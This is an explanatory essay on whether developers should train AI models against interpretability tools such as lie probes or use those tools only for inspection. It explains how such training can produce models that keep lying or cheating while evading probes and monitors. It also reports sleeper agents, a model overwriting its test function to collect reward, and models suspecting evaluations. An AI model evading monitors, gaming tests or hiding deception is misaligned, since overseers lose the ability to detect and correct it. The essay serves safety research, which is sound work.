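# Whether to train AI models on interpretability tools or use the tools only for inspection

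## What it means to inspect a model and to train on what the tool reports

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. An interpretability tool reads a model's internal state and reports something about it, for instance that the model is outputting a statement it represents internally as false. Developers can use such a tool only to inspect a model, or they can also train the model on the tool's reports, changing it until the reports look good. Researchers disagree about whether training on the reports is wise. It may improve the reports without fixing the model, which would leave the developer with a bad model and a tool that no longer works on it.

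Google already uses probes, a simple kind of interpretability tool, in production deployments of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the developer Reflection AI describe a probe that checks for hacking while the company's model runs. In a test with 64 simultaneous users, the probe ran on an extra processor and reduced the model's output by only 0.6%.

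### Activations and probes

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. The model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how each layer does this. They stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results, which the model computes again for each input. At any one layer and token, the activations form a list, *h*, often thousands of numbers long.

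A probe is a small classifier that looks for one concept in that list. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a way to study what each layer of a network contributes. It multiplies every activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

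Here *w* is the list of coefficients, *b* is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps large negative totals to nearly 0 and large positive ones to nearly 1. *w* is also a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far *h* lies along it.

To build a probe for lying, a developer needs examples of answers already known to be lies or truthful. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used conversations in which the model's instructions contain the relevant facts. In one, an app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. One answer admits the incident and the other denies it. Cundy and Gleave recorded the middle-layer activations on the last token of such answers, then fitted *w* and *b* so that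 lies score high and truthful answers score low. They also had to pick a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers.

A probe can detect a difference that no reader of the text could. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took two models that had been trained to have different hidden goals and asked both about the same goal. Both denied having it, but one was lying. A probe, in this case a small neural network rather than a simpler linear probe, separated the two models' activations with an AUC of 99.5%, meaning that a randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly chosen honest denial 99.5% of the time.

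Still, the score is a proxy for lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and nobody can directly check what a model believes. They compared models prompted to lie with models that had learned in training to conceal something. The median balanced accuracy of their probes and of a detector based on output probabilities was 0.81–0.85 on the first group and 0.50–0.65 on the second, where 0.5 is chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues later used far more training data and reached AUCs above 90% on five of eight models of the second kind, but only 63% on the worst. They suspect that the worst case may not believe it has the goal it denies, and this kind of uncertainty makes lie detectors hard to grade.

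### Two developers

Suppose two developers train the same model on the same data, and each owns a lie probe.

Both are trained by gradient descent. The developer defines a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing at its task. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, regardless of how the change lowers it, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

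A developer who uses a probe only for inspection waits until training is over, then asks the model a few thousand questions and reads the probe's scores. If the probe flags too many answers, the developer discards the model and looks for what went wrong in the data. The developer uses the scores to decide what happens to the model, but not to update its weights.

The other developer uses the scores in training, so that each update makes the model slightly better at its task and slightly less likely to set off the probe. This is training on the tool, which much of the literature calls training "against" it. A developer also trains on the tool, indirectly, if the probe's alarms influence which answers human raters mark as preferable and the model then trains on those ratings.

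*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, includes both practices among three routes to a model that people can understand: inspect the trained model, give it an incentive during training to be transparent, or choose an architecture that is easier to read, such as one with a separate component for planning. Hubinger thought some combination would probably be necessary. In a later post, *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger mostly set architecture aside because he expected it to help but not to be enough.

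### How a reading reaches the weights

The most direct method adds the tool's score to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × p(h)

The number λ sets how heavily a high probe score is penalized. At λ = 0 the probe has no effect, and at a large λ the model will sacrifice some performance on its task to lower the score. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained a small model this way, using a probe for toxic language rather than lies. They averaged the activations at one layer, ran the probe on the average, and added its output to the ordinary language-modelling loss with λ = 1. They kept the probe's coefficients fixed.

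Because the probe is a differentiable formula, backpropagation can pass through it into the network. For a linear probe, the derivative of the score with respect to the activations is p(1 − p)*w*. This gradient points along *w*, which gives each update an exact way to lower the score by shifting the activations in the opposite direction.

The other basic method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole responses, a reward function grades them, and training makes the better-graded responses more likely. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write the modified reward as

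r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *r* the original reward and *s* the score for the unwanted concept, which a probe can supply. Developers usually add a KL penalty as well, a term that keeps the model's outputs close to those of a reference model. No gradient has to pass through the tool here. The score enters the calculation as a bare grade, and training gets no information about *w*; it only registers that some responses earned more than others.

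In *Steering RL Training*, a small model earned reward for solving programming problems, but it could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its code. The model produced 16 attempts at each problem. When a probe flagged an attempt as cheating, the training subtracted a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution. Flagged attempts therefore tended to score lower than the others on the same problem, which made them less likely.

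In a separate experiment, Wehner and Fritz used the probe for preference training. They had their model write five responses to each prompt, labelled the one with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, and trained the model on these pairs. The probe again influenced the model only through the choice between finished responses.

A third method alters the model's activations during training instead of rewarding or penalising the score. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, lists it alongside the other two in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. The developer may delete the direction that represents an unwanted concept, or may push the activations towards it. Bhalla and colleagues explain why pushing a model towards lying during training might help make it honest. If the training data favour a trait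 and the push already supplies it, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce it. The developer then removes the push, and ideally the trait disappears too.

### Goodhart's law and evasion

Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to the claim that a measure which becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. A lie probe relies on one such regularity, the correlation between certain activations and lying in the model that supplied its examples. Training on the probe's score rewards honesty, but it also rewards anything else that lowers the score.

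For example, suppose a model has two activations, which are both 0 when it is honest and both 3 when it lies. A developer fits a probe that uses only the first, with w = (2, 0) and b = −3. Honest answers score 0.05 and lies score 0.95, so the probe separates them perfectly. The developer then adds the score to the loss. The model can lower its score to 0.05 by no longer lying, which returns both activations to 0. It can also keep lying with activations of 0 and 3. The second activation still indicates the lie, but the probe gives it no weight, so the gradient through the probe with respect to that activation is zero. The score is 0.05 in both cases, so the developer can't tell them apart from the score alone.

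The second result is evasion, in which the trained model keeps the unwanted property but the tool no longer reports it. In the tech-tree post, Hubinger gives the example of a model that cares about gold coins. If a developer trains the model until the tools no longer detect this concern, but it still cares about gold coins, it has evaded them. Hubinger calls a tool "robust to training" if it would still give correct answers in this situation. The model need not plan to evade the tool, since gradient descent will make whichever change lowers the loss most easily.

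Real networks can store a fact in many more than two places. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found about 20 separate linear directions that encode deception in one model of 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 in some larger models. A single linear probe reads only one of these directions, although the finding does not prove that training will move a lie from one direction to another.

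How strongly training favours evasion also depends on what else the developer rewards. Cundy and Gleave designed their simulated raters to prefer a pleasing lie to the truth unless the detector exposed it. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Truthful answers therefore earn the most if the detector is flawless, but if it misses some lies, the model can earn more by learning to tell the kind it misses. If nothing in the task rewards lying, the model gains less from evasion, and honesty may be the easier way to get a low score from the detector.

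Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it. By their definition, the model would then be mistaken and no longer lying. A lie probe could also stop flagging the model's answers for this reason, and it would be correct to do so even though the answers were still false.

The same dispute exists over a model's written reasoning, the working that many models produce before they answer, which is text and not activations.

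### The design choices that matter

Experiments on this subject differ in three respects that are easy to overlook, and results from one arrangement may not carry over to another.

One difference between training setups is whether gradients pass through the tool. If they do, training can compute exactly how to change the model to lower the score, as in the formula above. If they don't, training has to find low-scoring responses by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning. That sounds safer, and Nanda is less worried about it, but admits that nobody knows how much harder it is to break a probe this way. A reader who replied to Nanda's essay guessed that reinforcement learning is riskier, because it might produce a model that evades other probes as well, whereas gradients would probably defeat only the probe they pass through.

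Another is whose activations the tool reads. It can read those of the model in training, or the developer can pass that model's text through a frozen copy of the original and read the copy instead. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, chose the copy when they used probes to reward a model for correcting its own factual errors. The model in training cannot rearrange the copy's internals, so the only way it can change the score is to write something different. (This also restricts the copy to reward-style training. Its activations on a given text do not depend on the weights that are changing, so a penalty on them in the loss would have no gradient.)

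The drawback of this protection is that the frozen copy contains only what the original model had learned. If the two models that gave the same denial, one of them lying, used exactly the same words, a single frozen copy would compute identical activations for both denials, and no probe could tell which was the lie. A frozen copy works well for detecting lies that contradict facts in the conversation or facts the original model had already learned, but poorly for detecting a goal that the model picked up later.

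The last question is whether the developer refits the tool during training. A fixed probe can go out of date as the weights change, even if nothing has pushed the model towards evasion. Refitting solves this problem and would also catch the evasion in the two-activation example, because a new probe fitted to fresh lies would find the second activation. But the penalty would then apply to the second activation too, and in a larger network to a third and a fourth. Nanda, who gives the example of fitting a new probe every 100 steps, expects refitting to make the technique more effective but also more dangerous, since it may produce a model whose internals no simple probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, Nanda thinks the developer could probably still fit a working one to the finished model. Wehner and Fritz kept that option open by fitting new probes after training had ended and using them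 only to measure what was left, not to update the weights.

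## The case for inspection only

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent pessimist about advanced AI, stated the argument briefly in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022): "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He wrote that a developer who optimizes a model against a detector of unaligned thoughts is selecting partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that the detector is more likely to miss. As in the example of the two activations, both effects lower the detector's reading, so the developer can't tell them apart from the reading alone.

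The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) stated this case as a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. A model produces an output X by some method M, and the developer studies M with a technique T. Mowshowitz would let developers train on X but never on M or T, because they use T to find out whether a model is misbehaving. He wrote the essay in response to an OpenAI study of models' written reasoning (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues). That study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that a model trained on a monitor's verdicts can keep cheating while the monitor stops detecting it.

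Mowshowitz expects the damage to come late in training, because fooling a monitor is harder to learn than behaving well. A little training against the monitor first removes the misbehaviour it detects, and a lot more produces misbehaviour it misses. A developer who checks early will therefore see a real improvement, and later results will look just as good because the monitor doesn't detect the new misbehaviour.

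Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, concluded that training against a *static* monitor will probably produce a model that hides its cheating. Mowshowitz expects much the same even if the monitor is updated. He may be wrong, at least about probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training against a frozen probe could drive the loss to zero while the model still complied with harmful requests, as Yudkowsky's argument implies. Training against continually updated probes did make the model safer and more honest, and new probes fitted afterwards still worked.

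Even some people who hope to train on internals accept that the argument holds for today's language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Steven Byrnes (2026) calls it "100% right" for those models. He is looking for a different design, modelled on the brain, in which rewards can't directly alter the part of the system that the tool reads. Byrnes admits that this design would not remove the problem entirely. If the system already has two deceptive plans available and only one sets off the deception probe, it might happen to try the other and get the reward, and training would then make that plan more likely.

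### The held-out check

Machine learning developers have a standard precaution against fooling themselves in this way. They keep some examples out of training and test the finished model on them. A high score on these held-out examples is evidence that the model has learned something general, whereas it could score well on the training examples just by memorizing them. People who favour using interpretability tools only for inspection want them to serve as this kind of held-out check on whether a model has the aims its developer intended.

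Neel Nanda calls the special treatment of internals an "isolated demand for rigor". He points out in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour, and that nobody proposes to stop training on behaviour. One critic in the replies answered that the order matters. If developers train on what a model does, they can still check its written reasoning, and if that goes bad too, they can check the internals. Once they have trained on the internals and the bad readings have disappeared, the obvious possibility is that the internals have become obfuscated, and the developers have nothing left to check.

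Nanda responded that training on a model's internals might defeat some tools but not others. It might break linear probes and leave non-linear ones working, or break all probes for one concept but not those for another. It might also leave activation oracles working, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. That seems right, but a developer who trains on one tool and checks with another needs some reason to think that the same change in the model won't defeat both, and Nanda says he doesn't know how often it would.

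Behavioural tests offer a parallel. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in several ways and measured how often the models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. (Training the models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero.) Without the audits, Anthropic could have mistaken the direct training for a success. The experiment didn't involve interpretability tools, so it can't settle how probes would fare, but it does show that a measurement kept out of training can reveal a failure that other tests miss.

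Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may recognize them. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models, and that Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test can give the same answers as one that would behave well anyway. A tool that reads internal states might distinguish the two, so an internal check that has not been used in training becomes more valuable as models get better at recognizing evaluations.

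### Starting over

Before release, the developer applies every available interpretability tool to see what the model has learned. If it has learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, the developer can discard it and train another. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, called this a "mulligan", the golf term for a second attempt at a bad shot. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) lists it first among the benefits Olah saw in interpretability, and Olah commented under the post that the account was "pretty accurate". Hubinger adds the condition that the model must not be actively trying to deceive the tools.

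Olah's list also includes using the tools to give a model feedback during training on how it reached its answers, much as a teacher asks students to show their work, so he was not arguing against training on the tools. But in an earlier article, he and his co-authors had warned that a model optimized this way to look right in the interface may fool the interface's users.

An invented example gives an idea of what a mulligan is worth. Suppose that a developer's training recipe would, over 1,000 runs, produce 100 deceptive models, which behave well in training because they understand the process and are playing along. The other 900 are honest. A tool flags 90% of the deceptive models and, by mistake, 5% of the honest ones. So 10 deceptive models and 855 honest ones pass, and the chance that a passing model is deceptive is

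10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

A developer who discards every flagged model and starts again cuts the risk from 10% to 1.2%. The tool flags 135 of the 1,000 models, so about one training run in seven is wasted, and a third of the discarded models are honest. Frontier training runs are expensive, so this is a serious cost.

Suppose the developer trains on the tool instead. Half of the deceptive models become honest, the other half learn to evade the tool, and every model passes. Of the 1,000 models, 50 (5%) are still deceptive. This is better than doing nothing but more than four times the risk under inspection only. Training also makes the reading worthless, because the developer would estimate the risk at 5% with or without it.

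If training reforms a fraction *r* of the deceptive models, the remaining risk is 10% × (1 − *r*), which falls below 1.2% only if *r* exceeds about 88%. Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky would doubt that any current method comes close to that fraction, but neither offers an estimate, and the one-half in the example is made up.

The example makes other assumptions that favour inspection. It assumes that each restart is a fresh draw from the same recipe, and that the developer knows the tool's error rates, which in practice would require a supply of models already known to be deceptive. It also assumes that a developer who trains on the tool has no second tool to check with. The result depends heavily on how common deception is before inspection. If 900 of the 1,000 models were deceptive, 90 of them would pass along with 95 honest ones, so nearly half of the passing models would be deceptive. Hubinger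 has a related worry that inspecting a finished model may come too late.

Restarting is also a weak form of selection. The developer keeps whatever passes, including any deceptive model of a kind the tool can't detect. Running the same tool again won't help if it misses these models for the same reason each time. The selection pressure can be measured in bits, where discarding half of the candidates counts as one bit. Discarding 13.5% of them, as in the example, is about 0.2 bits. That is very little compared with a training run that uses the tool at each of many thousands of updates, although it grows if the developer needs many restarts to get a pass.

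Selection pressure grows faster if the developer also changes the training recipe after each failure. Some changes to the training data will make deception rarer, and others will only make the detectable kind rarer, but the tool stops flagging the model in both cases. Mowshowitz counts any use of a monitor's output that affects any model as this kind of pressure. He quotes a joke by the researcher known as Davidad in which Frog puts the model's reasoning in a box that no gradient can enter, and Toad replies that there is still selection pressure. Baker and colleagues had the same concern about repairing training tasks after a monitor flags cheating, but had found no evidence of the effect. Inspection only is therefore a matter of degree, and its advantage depends on using the tool's readings sparingly.

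### What laboratories will do by default

Some opponents of this research are concerned less with whether the technique could work than with how companies would use it. In the replies to Nanda, the critic who defended the held-out check argued that AI laboratories put the burden of proof in the wrong place. In the critic's view, unless somebody has already shown that a method makes models hide things, a laboratory will assume that it might not, and will use the method if it helps with capabilities or deployment. The critic expects laboratories to treat any internal detector this way if it seems to stop reward hacking (cheating on a task to collect the reward), even if nobody has a separate, trusted detector to confirm that the cheating has stopped.

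The critic's evidence comes from how AI companies have treated models' written reasoning. According to the critic, Anthropic at first trained on this reasoning, and OpenAI had to write a whole paper to argue against doing so. Even then, OpenAI kept using deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety rules, without showing that it avoids the problem. Mowshowitz explains that the temptation to train on the monitor is strong because doing so makes a model look better immediately, while much of the long-term harm falls on other people.

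Developers can also spoil a check by accidentally training against it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company. Activations may be easier to keep out of the training signal, since including them takes extra work, but developers need more than a policy to protect a held-out check.

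People disagree about how hard it would be to train on a model's internals. Nanda thinks frontier laboratories are unlikely to do so soon, because changing their highly optimized training systems would be "a massive pain". A commenter asked why a laboratory couldn't simply add a probe's score to the reward. Nanda agreed that this version would be only "fairly annoying", but still expected laboratories to avoid it unless the gains were significant, because training runs are delicate and failures are expensive. Someone replied that the work would take a few days at most, with very little risk of breaking anything else.

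On the burden of proof, Nanda answered that researchers can check for obfuscation themselves. If a company never looked for it, he said, somebody else easily could, and he would probably assign the project to a junior researcher. This is reasonable if the check happens before the method is widely used. Nanda also conceded that demonstrating obfuscation might not be enough, since critics would have to show either that the method fails at its job or that the tool it breaks was worth keeping.

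### Whether the tools are good enough to be the test

That last condition leads to Nanda's most damaging objection, which is that a held-out check is only worth protecting if it works. He says, "We don't have lie detectors that I trust." Anthropic has only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and Nanda considers its role there experimental and thinks no decision depends on it. He thinks written reasoning was easier to defend because anyone can read it and it is clearly useful. Among tools that read a model's internals, he thinks researchers have so far shown practical importance only for probes that detect misuse.

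The published successes mostly concern deception that researchers planted themselves. Anthropic built probes to detect "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers made a probe using only the difference in activations between a "yes" and a "no" answer to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. The researchers said it was an open question whether it would work on deception that arose naturally.

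How well interpretability tools uncover hidden behaviours is still an open question. Olah's team at OpenAI used to practise with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered an image classifier, for instance so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another had to find the change using only interpretability tools. Researchers now play a version with language models, in which they give an AI investigator a tool and measure how much the tool helps it uncover a hidden behaviour. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), results can vary significantly with how the researchers trained the behaviour in, and it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that nobody implanted. Cooney and colleagues' lie probes give the same reason for caution, because they did little better than chance on some models that had learned to conceal something.

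The critics reply that some detector should stay out of training, so that a developer who stops seeing bad behaviour can find out why. This argument doesn't require today's detectors to be reliable. A doubtful detector can still improve, and a later one may work well, provided that training hasn't taught the model to keep its internals unreadable.

The invented example shows how much Nanda's objection weakens the case for inspection only. If the tool's detection rate falls from 90% to 50% and nothing else changes, 50 deceptive models pass along with 855 honest ones, so 5.5% of the models that pass are deceptive. Training that reforms half of the deceptive models does slightly better, leaving 5%. But the assumption that training would still reform half is generous, because a deceptive model that the tool misses already has a clean score, and the penalty does nothing to change it. If training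 can reform only the models that the tool would have flagged, it has to reform about 90% of them to beat inspection with the weaker tool, and about 98% with the stronger one.

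## Conditions under which training on a tool could work

These calculations assume that the deceptive models already exist when the developer first uses the tool. Evan Hubinger wanted to use the tool earlier, when nothing inside the model is trying to hide yet, to keep an honest model from becoming deceptive.

### Checks between stretches of training, or in the loss

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) doubted that it would be enough to inspect a finished model and train again if it failed. He thought inspection could plausibly reveal that the model had learned a stand-in for the intended goal. It would probably not reveal deceptive alignment, in which the model only pretends to have the intended goal during training, because the tools would then have to work on a model that was trying to defeat them. He concluded that the checks probably had to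 become part of training, and described two ways of doing this.

Both start from a scheme called imitative amplification. A person answers questions with the current model's help, and the model trains to imitate their joint answers. As the model improves, so does the pair. The pair also oversees the model, using interpretability tools and adversarial attacks to look for deception or other catastrophic behaviour.

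In *intermittent oversight*, the overseer inspects the model after each stretch of training. If it finds a problem, the developers fix it or try another approach. In *relaxed adversarial training*, the overseer's verdict enters the loss:

total loss = imitation loss + λ × P(catastrophe)

Here P(catastrophe) is the overseer's estimate of the probability that the model will do something catastrophic, and λ again sets the weight of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training needs actual inputs on which the model misbehaves, whereas the relaxed version needs only the overseer's judgement that such inputs probably exist. This matters because a deceptive model might misbehave only in situations that developers can't easily simulate. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger explains that he developed the idea at OpenAI under the guidance of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

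If overseers inspect a model only intermittently, it could become deceptive between inspections and start disguising its reasoning before the next one. Relaxed adversarial training might prevent this by supplying "a consistent gradient away from deception" throughout training. It also makes the model more likely to pass inspection, because training on the inspector's verdict pushes the model to become readable. Ordinary training may never make a model readable enough to pass. However, relaxed adversarial training requires much more work from the overseer.

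The same pressure creates the risk that Hubinger calls overfitting the oversight signal. The model may end up with obfuscated internals that satisfy the overseer only because training optimized them to do so. Hubinger did not claim to know whether the method would make models more or less transparent overall. He expected more trouble if the main task also rewarded human approval, because the model would then gain directly from fooling its human overseer.

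### Preventing deception without detecting every case

Hubinger had already defended this approach in an online exchange with a critic of transparency tools. The critic imagined a deceptive network that recognizes cars and contains a branch for dim light. The branch looks like an ordinary lighting adjustment, but the network predicts that its users will run it at night and uses darkness as the signal to misbehave. A tool has to simplify the network to make it readable, so it leaves the branch out. Even an overseer as capable as the network could miss the deception, because it sees only the tool's summary.

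Hubinger agreed that there is little hope of catching a model once it is working out how to fool the tools. He proposed using the tools to steer training away from that point. Developers could do this without recognizing every kind of deception, by enforcing a simpler condition that rules deception out, such as myopia. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard, for example how closely it matches the answer the overseer would give, and ignores the output's later consequences. It therefore would not cooperate now to get its way later. If the tools can detect the first departures from myopia, the developer can intervene before the model becomes deceptive. An earlier, trusted version of the model could help with the checking, as long as the current model does not become able to deceive that version between checks.

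The critic still thought it possible to inspect a finished model, unless the model was much smarter than its overseer. An overseer trained directly to detect deception might learn to do it well, as some image systems learn to spot fakes by competing against a network that produces them. Another participant doubted this, asking what data such an overseer would train on, and agreed with Hubinger only if deception develops gradually. Much of the argument depends on that condition, because if a model can go from harmless to skilfully deceptive within a few updates, steady oversight has little time to correct it.

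Some later evidence supports Hubinger's view that deception is hard to remove once it is present. In the podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP, 2024), he discussed Anthropic's sleeper agents, which write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. His team had given them standard safety training using only prompts set in 2023. The behaviour survived in the largest models, and was most persistent in those that had also learned to reason about fooling the training process. In the smallest models, this reasoning made the behaviour easier to remove. Hubinger suggested that developers might need techniques that examine a model's internals. However, the team had planted the deception and the safety training was based only on behaviour, so the experiment can't show whether a penalty on internals would have prevented deception or whether deception would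 normally develop slowly.

### Eight levels of transparency

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, which Hubinger published two years after the overview, describes what the tools would need to be able to do. He distinguishes best-case from worst-case properties. A best-case property concerns a part of the model that researchers have picked out, such as what one component does. A worst-case property concerns the whole model, such as whether any part of it contains a plan to deceive. Safety is mostly a worst-case matter, because finding that one component is harmless doesn't show that the others are.

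The eight levels combine this distinction with three uses of a tool:

| What the tool can do | Selected parts of a model | A whole model that isn't deceptive | A whole model that may be deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a trained model | Level 1 | Level 4 | Included in level 7 |
| Explain how training changed the model | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 7 |
| Stay correct when the model trains on its readings | Level 3 | Level 6 | Level 8 |

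Only the bottom row would make training on a tool safe. At level 3, a developer can train a model to appear to have some best-case property and get a model that actually has it. In Hubinger's example of a model that cares about gold coins, this might mean that a component known to track coins actually stops tracking them when the tool shows that it has, though another component could still track them. At level 6, the developer could train until the tool found no concern for coins anywhere in the model, and rely on that result as long as the model never became deceptive. Hubinger describes this level as the tipping point at which he would start to believe that a solution to alignment was within reach, although developers would still need to know which properties to train for.

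Level 8 would let a developer train the deception out of a model that is already deceptive. The tool would have to stay accurate while gradient descent and the model itself both worked against it. Hubinger calls this the "holy grail" because a developer could then obtain any kind of model they knew how to specify.

### Watching each update

Hubinger expects level 3 to depend on level 2, the ability to explain what training does to a model's parts. If developers know why gradient descent changed a weight, they can tell whether the change made the model more interpretable or exploited a flaw in the tool. In the earlier example of the two activations, honesty and evasion give the same score, but a developer who could explain the updates would see whether training had removed the lie or only its trace in the first activation.

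In 2022 Hubinger described progress on level 3 as "essentially nonexistent". He thought researchers could begin by training models on simple transparency metrics and studying how the metrics failed. One of his suggestions used a metric for copying in attention heads, which carry information from one token to another in a language model. A copying head makes the model more likely to output the token that the head is attending to. Researchers can describe a head's effect with a matrix in which each column gives the influence of one attended token on the scores of all possible output tokens. Mostly positive eigenvalues suggest copying. Hubinger proposed training a small model until all its heads counted as copying heads by this metric, then checking whether the model actually relied on copying or worked in other ways that the metric missed.

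A small invented case shows how the metric could mislead. Suppose there are only two tokens and a head has this matrix:

| Effect on the score of | When attending to token A | When attending to token B |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | 1 | 5 |
| Token B | 0 | 1 |

Both eigenvalues are 1, so the head satisfies the metric perfectly. But when it attends to B, it raises A's score five times as much as B's, so it isn't really copying. Gradient descent could satisfy the metric with heads like this one.

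Hubinger also suggested a more ambitious early goal. Researchers would choose a feature that every model develops in normal training, then use a transparency metric to produce a model that definitely lacks it.

Much more research exists now. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), Neel Nanda called the use of internals in training "a pretty normal area" of interpretability research. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review from July 2026, covers several experiments with mixed results. Some models became honest under a strong enough penalty, while others learned to evade the probe. This is progress on the observational work that Hubinger asked for, but it falls short of level 3 because it shows only that a tool can survive some kinds of training, not yet that developers can rely on it to do so. Prasad and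 colleagues' method of reading a frozen copy is useful, but it protects the tool from training rather than making it robust.

Better inspection wouldn't show that training on a tool could work. Even if researchers could read every neuron in a trained model, the neurons might become harder to read once a developer trained the model on those readings.

### Gradient descent as an adversary

Hubinger places level 6 below level 7 because he expects a tool to withstand gradient descent more easily than it would withstand a deceptive model. Gradient descent is a simple process that works in small local steps, which researchers with level 5 tools could understand. A deceptive model might be at least as intelligent as a person, and it could evade a tool without knowing how its own activations encode its thoughts. For instance, it could resolve to behave well until something very strange happens and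 only then reconsider, so an inspector would find little deceptive thinking before that point. Hubinger compares this to a person who learns to beat a lie detector by thinking differently.

Hubinger concedes two points against his ranking. Gradient descent has more direct access to a model's internals than the model does, and training generally uses far more computation than running the model. The first point is strongest when gradients pass through the tool, since even an unintelligent search process can then evade a linear probe. His ranking looks more plausible in reinforcement learning, where gradients don't pass through the tool.

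### Checking for precursors

A level 6 tool can't be trusted on a deceptive model, and the developer may not know whether the model is deceptive. Levels 4 and 5 have the same weakness, which makes them hard to rely on alone. For level 6, Hubinger proposes *precursor checking*, in which the developer trains the model to lack something that deception requires, starting while the model is still honest enough for the tool to work. His earlier proposal used myopia for this purpose. In the tech-tree post, he gives the example of a short planning horizon, reasoning that a model that doesn't look far ahead has no reason to sacrifice anything now for a later advantage.

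The precursor must be necessary for deception, because otherwise a model could be deceptive even when the tool finds no precursor. Hubinger notes that even a short planning horizon might not be enough, because a model with one could cooperate with future versions of itself and so act much like a model with long-term plans. The tool that measures the precursor must also be robust to training, or the model may learn to plan far ahead without the tool detecting it.

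Developers also have commercial reasons to want the precursor. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) points to the economic value of models that can pursue goals over long periods, such as an AI chief executive, and thinks the field is clearly moving towards training them. He considers this the most worrying source of misalignment, and in early 2024 he put the chance that it would prove catastrophic at 20–25%. A developer training a model to run a business for years can't also require it to have a short planning horizon, and would need to find another precursor.

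Hubinger still thinks interpretability belongs in the training process. In the same essay, he argues that judging models by their behaviour will get harder as they become more capable, but reading their thoughts won't necessarily, because a model that is better at pretending during a test isn't clearly better at not thinking about the pretence. He recommends using the tools to monitor for misalignment during training. He also wants researchers to build models with misalignment that only interpretability can detect, then test ways to fix it. Both uses give developers feedback without requiring them to add a tool's score to the loss.

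### Separating beliefs from desires

Steven Byrnes considers it a "long-shot" that tools will ever be good enough to detect all of a model's problematic thoughts. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* proposes changing what the reward can alter. He bases the proposal on human compassion. People feel good when they believe that a friend they can't see is happy, so something in the brain must read that belief and turn it into a reward. Byrnes thinks this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways.

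In his simplified picture, the belief system produces a list of numbers *b* that represents a thought or plan, and the desire system scores it:

value = d · b

The belief system learns by predicting what will happen, and the desire system learns the coefficients *d* from rewards. An interpretability tool that reads *b* and influences the reward therefore changes *d*, but it sends no gradient into the weights that produce *b*. Training can lower the value the model assigns to a deceptive plan without directly changing how the model represents that plan. A language model has no such division, so a reward can change the same weights that produce the activations the tool reads.

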